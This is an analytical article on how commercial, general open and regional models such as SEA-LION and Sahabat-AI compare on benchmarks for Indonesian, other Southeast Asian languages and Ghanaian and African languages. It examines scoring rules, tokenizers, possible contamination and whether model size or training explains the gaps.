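Anyone who wants a chatbot for Indonesian or Javanese can choose a commercial model, a general open model, or a regional one such as SEA-LION or Sahabat-AI. Even when all three are scored on the same test, the results don't show why one kind scores best, because the models also differ in size, age and training, and some tests evaluate them differently.

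### How SEA-HELM arrives at one number

SEA-HELM is a public leaderboard for Southeast Asian languages. The 2025 version by Susanto and colleagues covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and the 2026 version adds Malay and Burmese. It has no tests in Indonesia's local languages. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, runs the leaderboard and also develops SEA-LION, one of the model families tested on it.

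The instructions are in the language under test, and many tasks require the model to put a set word before its answer (in Indonesian, *Jawaban*, "answer"). If the model omits the word, the scoring program treats the response as empty, even if the answer is right. For instruction-following tests, the program multiplies accuracy by the share of responses in the correct language. For conversation, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-3.5, and the score depends on how often the tested model wins. Susanto and colleagues now use GPT-4.1 as the judge.

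The overall score takes three steps:

1. The program corrects each test for guessing and puts it on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. It averages the tests within each skill, then the skills within each language.
3. It averages the languages.

The skills tested include understanding, reasoning, text generation, following instructions, conversation, knowledge, culture and safety, though some languages lack tests for some of them. Every language counts equally in the overall score, so a model that gains seven points in Burmese and none elsewhere rises as much as one that gains a point in each of the seven languages. The Indonesian score is more useful than the overall score to someone who needs only Indonesian.

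In 2025, each model took the tests once, with randomness switched off. In 2026, each model takes them eight times with its default settings, and the program averages the results for each question. It then draws 2,000 random samples of the questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores for each sample to get a 95% range. The eight runs reduce the effect of a lucky answer, but they can't make up for a test with few or bad questions.

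### What regional training added to a 120-billion-parameter model

SEA-LION v4.8 came out in September 2026 in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. AI Singapore started from NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 models and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages, English, reasoning and code. The larger model's SEA-HELM score rose from 49.30 to 63.44. The last column below averages the separate skill scores that AI Singapore also published, which should give roughly the same rises:

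| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Rise | Rise according to skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 34.5 | 35.1 |
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
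| All seven | 49.30 | 63.44 | 14.1 | 12.6 |

The overall scores and skill scores don't agree, and some numbers seem to be in the wrong rows. In Thai, the skill scores of Nemotron 3 Super average 58.66, which is the overall score listed for a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Lightning's skill scores average 56.61, the overall score listed for Super. The same swap occurs in Vietnamese. In Filipino and Malay, SEA-LION's skill scores average exactly the overall scores listed for Nemotron 3 Super. The Indonesian check is the least certain, because each of the five models has the same score for conversation as for text generation, so one set is presumably a copy of the other.

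The main result holds despite these errors. Burmese and Tamil account for most of the improvement in both sets of figures, while the model improved much less in Indonesian, where the original was already strong. The large rises in the Thai and Vietnamese scores are doubtful.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from regional text. After the first round of training, SEA-LION generated answers and was trained to favour the tokens that a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion parameters, rated as more likely. This may have improved its general ability as well as its Burmese. The 120B model improved by 14.1 points and the 30B model by 4.7, even though the 120B model was trained on 33.5 billion tokens in the first round and the 30B model on 150 billion. AI Singapore suggests that larger models benefit more from regional training, but the 120B model also had more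 training steps after the first round, so size isn't the only difference.

Formatting may also explain part of the rise. Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.00 in Burmese on culture, knowledge, reasoning and safety. A model that understands no Burmese would score about zero after the correction for guessing, but so would one that often left out the required answer word. In Tamil, the score for understanding rose from 17.89 to 80.04, and some of that gain could come from learning to answer in the expected form. Comparing the share of responses that the program treated as empty before and after training would show how much.

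### Scripts that break into many pieces

A tokenizer divides text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has few entries for a script, the tokenizer breaks words in that script into many small pieces. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil text as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did.

This makes training less efficient. Suppose a Tamil sentence takes 20 tokens with the old tokenizer and 100 with Nemotron's. A budget of one billion tokens then covers 10 million such sentences instead of 50 million. Users notice this too, because a long Tamil document fills the context window sooner and takes more computation to process. Replacing the tokenizer would mean changing the parts of the model that handle token input and output, which AI Singapore left for later work.

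Tamil gained more than any other language despite its poor tokenization, so the tokenizer can't be an absolute limit, although AI Singapore calls it a fundamental bottleneck. Nobody trained the same model with two tokenizers, which would show how many points a poor tokenizer takes off the score. The comparison has no scores for Khmer or Lao.

Tokenizers may also help explain why some starting models suit the region better. Google says the SEA-LION team chose its Gemma 2 model for version 3 partly because the tokenizer had more entries for the target languages. Susanto and colleagues also suggest Gemma's large vocabulary as a possible reason for its high scores. Poor vocabulary coverage is probably less of a problem for Indonesian and for local languages written in the Latin alphabet, because Latin letters are common in every vocabulary. A tokenizer can still split Buginese words into more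 pieces than Indonesian words.

### The same recipe on two starting models

The third version of SEA-LION is a better test of regional training because its developers applied nearly the same recipe to two models of similar size. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% code. They then taught both models to follow instructions. These are some of the SEA-HELM scores, compared with the ordinary conversational versions:

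| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama after regional training | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma after regional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian language tasks | 51.5 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Indonesian instructions | 77.1 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 94.3 |
| Indonesian conversation | 56.4 | 62.7 | 68.8 | 65.9 |
| Tamil language tasks | 15.4 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

Regional training improved Llama's scores on all four tests and Gemma's on three. But the ordinary Gemma beat the regional Llama on all four, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the regional training. On the Indonesian language tasks, the ordinary Gemma also beat two other regional models of about its size, Sailor2 8B (49.0) and SeaLLMs 7B (42.7).

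"Regional training" is a loose name for this recipe, because one stage used about 9.5 million instructions and answers that were mostly in English and about reasoning, maths and code. Ng and colleagues report that this stage raised the average SEA-HELM score by 7.9 points for Llama and 7.5 for Gemma. The earlier stage, with the regional text, had added 6.1 and 7.2. The models also improved on a set of English tests, where Gemma went from 28.9 to 35.4. Some of a regional model's advantage therefore comes from more training of any kind. Isolating the effect of the regional text would require giving a copy of the same model an equal amount of extra training without it.

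The advantage may be shrinking as general models improve. *gemma4 SEA*, a third party's project page, reproduces SEA-HELM scores from April 2026. In those scores, the SEA-LION version leads the original by 10.5 points for Llama 3.1, 5.2 for Gemma 2 and only 0.6 for Qwen 3 VL, the newest of the three. The page also lists Gemma 4 31B, a general model, at about 72 overall, above the 120B SEA-LION's 63.44 in September. The page's figures are second-hand and from an earlier date, so a buyer should check them on the leaderboard.

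### Sahabat-AI and Gemini in local languages

SEA-HELM can't show whether regional models are better at Javanese or Madurese, but LoraxBench can. Aji and Cohn found no clear lead for regional models over general ones. Their detailed results include a useful set of relatives. Sahabat-AI, which the Indonesian technology company GoTo helped to develop, and SEA-LION v3 both come from Gemma 2 9B, and Google describes Sahabat-AI as built on SEA-LION. The scores below are for the casual registers:

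| Task and language | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 | Sahabat-AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural questions, Javanese | 59.4% | 65.9% | 72.4% | 77.3% |
| Cultural questions, Sundanese | 61.6% | 60.0% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Cultural questions, Madurese | 43.1% | 40.4% | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Causal reasoning, Javanese | 72.3% | 72.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Reading comprehension, Javanese | 69.1% | 62.5% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
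| Open questions, Javanese | 8.1% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 16.5% |

Sahabat-AI beat Gemma on every row, so further training can help at a fixed size. SEA-LION, which is derived from the same model, fell behind Gemma on three of the six rows. A regional label is therefore a poor guide to a model's quality, and buyers need to judge each model individually.

Gemini led Sahabat-AI by 5 points on the cultural questions in Javanese, 10 in Sundanese and 12 in Madurese. With 510 questions in each language, chance could explain part of the Javanese lead, but the other two are harder to explain by chance. These leads are on questions about widely shared customs rather than customs specific to Madura. Sahabat-AI did better on the open questions, where scores depend heavily on wording.

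Aji and Cohn write that the gap between commercial and open models is not so significant. Their claim fits the results on the reading task but not on causal reasoning in Javanese, where Gemini leads by 12 points, or 24 after correction for chance.

Reporting each model's best result also favours the open models slightly, because comparing probabilities gave them extra attempts on the multiple-choice tasks. If two models were equally able, a few more attempts at a 510-question test would raise one model's best score by about a point through luck alone. The gain could be larger for a model that does badly when it has to write the letter of its answer but well when the program compares probabilities.

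Even with the extra attempts, the conversational version of Sailor2 8B scored 34.7% on the Javanese cultural questions and 33.9% on the Sundanese ones, which is what guessing would earn. Yet it scored 74.0% in Javanese causal reasoning, and Kartiyasa and colleagues measured 70.5% for the same model on IndoCulture in Indonesian. A problem with the prompts or the scoring seems far more likely than a complete lack of knowledge. When an otherwise capable model scores at chance level, that is a reason to read its answers before drawing conclusions about its knowledge.

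### Global PIQA's local authors

The widest comparison of open and commercial models comes from *Global PIQA*, a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries built it, most of them language-technology researchers who speak the languages. The organisers offered them co-authorship instead of pay.

Each group had to supply at least 100 questions that an ordinary speaker could answer, each with one right and one wrong option. The organisers encouraged questions about local food, customs, objects and stories but let the groups choose their topics. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted all their questions without a language model. One group spent a month adapting sentences its members had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. The final local part has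 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, and about 60% refer to something specific to a culture. Another part has 103 shared questions, with four options each, translated into 131 varieties.

The best score from any model in some of the region's languages shows what such a test can and can't measure:

| Language | Local questions that are culturally specific | Best score, local questions | Best score, shared questions |
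|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Malay | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Javanese | 62% | 93% | 98% |
| Batak Karo | 34% | 98% | not tested |
| Sundanese | 6% | 70% | not tested |

In Indonesian, the questions have become too easy to separate the best models. The Sundanese score of 70% is oddly low, equivalent to only 40% after correcting for chance on a two-option test. Almost none of the questions are about Sundanese culture, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.6% on LoraxBench's causal questions in Sundanese, which also have two options. Scores reached 98% in Batak Karo, a North Sumatran language in the lowest resource class. The Sundanese questions are probably harder than the others, or some are ambiguous or have the wrong option marked as correct. Having Sundanese speakers who did not write the questions answer them would show which explanation is right.

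The shared questions are better for comparing regions. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model tested, averaged 82.4% on them, while some commercial models passed 90%. Gemma scored 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. The best model for each language averaged about 99% in Europe and 84% in sub-Saharan Africa, so Gemma trails by roughly 11 points in Europe and 23 in sub-Saharan Africa. These gaps somewhat overstate the lead of any single commercial model, because the best model is chosen separately for each language.

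Four small Nigerian languages lower the African average. The best scores were 32% in Ekpeye (close to the 25% expected from guessing), 37% in Idoma, 60% in Isoko and 66% in Urhobo. In the other 12 African languages with shared questions, the best models averaged 95%. Commercial models do well in languages such as Hausa and Swahili, but not in Ekpeye. Indonesia has hundreds of languages with as little text as these four, and Global PIQA covers four of the country's languages.

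### Ghanaian translations and an African leaderboard

Two tests of African languages also show commercial models ahead. Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026), in *Nsanku*, had 19 models translate Bible verses between English and 43 languages of Ghana, only one of which had appeared in the large international translation tests. All the models got essentially the same prompt, without solved examples. The score averages two measures of overlap with the published translation, BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters:

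| Model | Type | BLEU | chrF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Commercial | 24.60 | 29.16 | 26.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commercial | 22.46 | 27.28 | 24.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | Commercial | 21.15 | 25.24 | 23.20 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 16.48 | 25.25 | 20.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 13.72 | 24.87 | 19.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 13.23 | 23.66 | 18.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 11.38 | 22.73 | 17.05 |
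| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 6.78 | 19.35 | 13.06 |

The best commercial model beat the best open one by 6 points, 26.88 to 20.87. Most of this gap comes from BLEU. On chrF, Gemini leads Kimi K2 by about 4 points, and Kimi K2 is level with GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that the commercial models had memorized some of the verses. Reproducing a published translation creates long runs of matching words, which BLEU rewards. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated the scores. Testing on conversations or news reports would reduce this risk and would also be closer to what people want to translate.

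Small differences in the ranking mean little. The team lists Gemma 2 9B twice, as different revisions, with scores of 14.33 and 12.23. That difference is larger than the one between the two Llama models. No native speakers rated the translations, so it isn't clear whether a score of 27 means usable text.

Sahara, a leaderboard for African languages from UBC NLP, includes newer commercial models and shows a wider gap between commercial and open models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.67 and GPT-5 scored 50.03, while Command A, the highest open model listed, scored 29.93. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5, at 48.33, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.11, compared with 40.82 for its predecessor. The open models listed are from late 2024 and early 2025, up to a year older than Gemini 3 Pro, which may account for some of the gap.

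### Differences in how the models took the tests

The comparisons cover different languages and give the models different conditions:

| Test | Languages | Commercial models | Conditions that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-HELM, September 2026 | Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | None in AI Singapore's comparison | Eight runs, each model's default settings |
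| LoraxBench | Indonesian and 19 local languages | Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 | Best of several prompts, with more attempts for open models |
| Global PIQA | 141 varieties worldwide | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 | Commercial models reasoned before answering |
| Nsanku | 43 languages of Ghana | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 | One prompt for all, models of different ages |

Reasoning effort is hard to equalise across models. In *Global PIQA*, Gemini and Claude had a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, while GPT-5.4 ran on a "medium" setting, which isn't a fixed number of tokens. Step-by-step reasoning raised the strongest models' scores on ID-MoCQA by one to three points, so it could change which of two closely scored models ranks higher, but it could not explain a 23-point gap.

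Using one prompt for every model favours the models that happen to suit it. Picking the best of several prompts for each model avoids this, but a model can then score higher by luck. A tester could address both problems by choosing each model's prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

All these commercial models also have newer successors, so the scores probably understate what the best commercial models can now do in languages with some text online. The scores are weaker evidence of how far behind the open models are, because open models have improved too.

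### Is it size or openness?

If open models score lower than commercial ones, the cause must be something that tends to go with openness, such as smaller size, less training text in the language or less post-training. Publishing a model's weights doesn't itself make its answers worse. Companies don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, so researchers can't compare them with open models of the same size. Comparing open models of different sizes can still show how much size matters.

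In *Global PIQA*, accuracy rose with size but began to level off at 30 to 40 billion parameters. None of the open models tested had more than 120 billion, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones. The Ghanaian results include a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B and scored 1.4 points higher. At that rate, matching Gemini 2.5 Flash would take about six more sixfold increases, or a model tens of thousands of times larger. The smaller Llama is a later version, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of size, but size alone still seems unlikely to explain Gemini's lead.

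OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.06 in Ghana's languages, ten points below the company's GPT-4.1. It also scored slightly below the better entry for Gemma 2 9B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Here again, a model's training data and intended purpose seem to matter more than its number of parameters.

Large open models have kept up with commercial ones in languages with more text. Susanto and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o on the 2025 version of SEA-HELM. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), four of the ten best models were general open ones. Models trained specifically for Arabic did worse than both general open models and commercial ones, but the newest family of these was over a year old, so their low scores may reflect age more than any weakness of specialised training.

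The evidence therefore suggests that training accounts for more of the commercial lead in small languages than size does, though nobody has measured how much size contributes. For Indonesia, the most useful next comparison would test current commercial models, Gemma 4 31B, a very large open model and the latest SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI on LoraxBench, with the same number of attempts each. It should include the original version of each regional model, because only that comparison holds size nearly constant.
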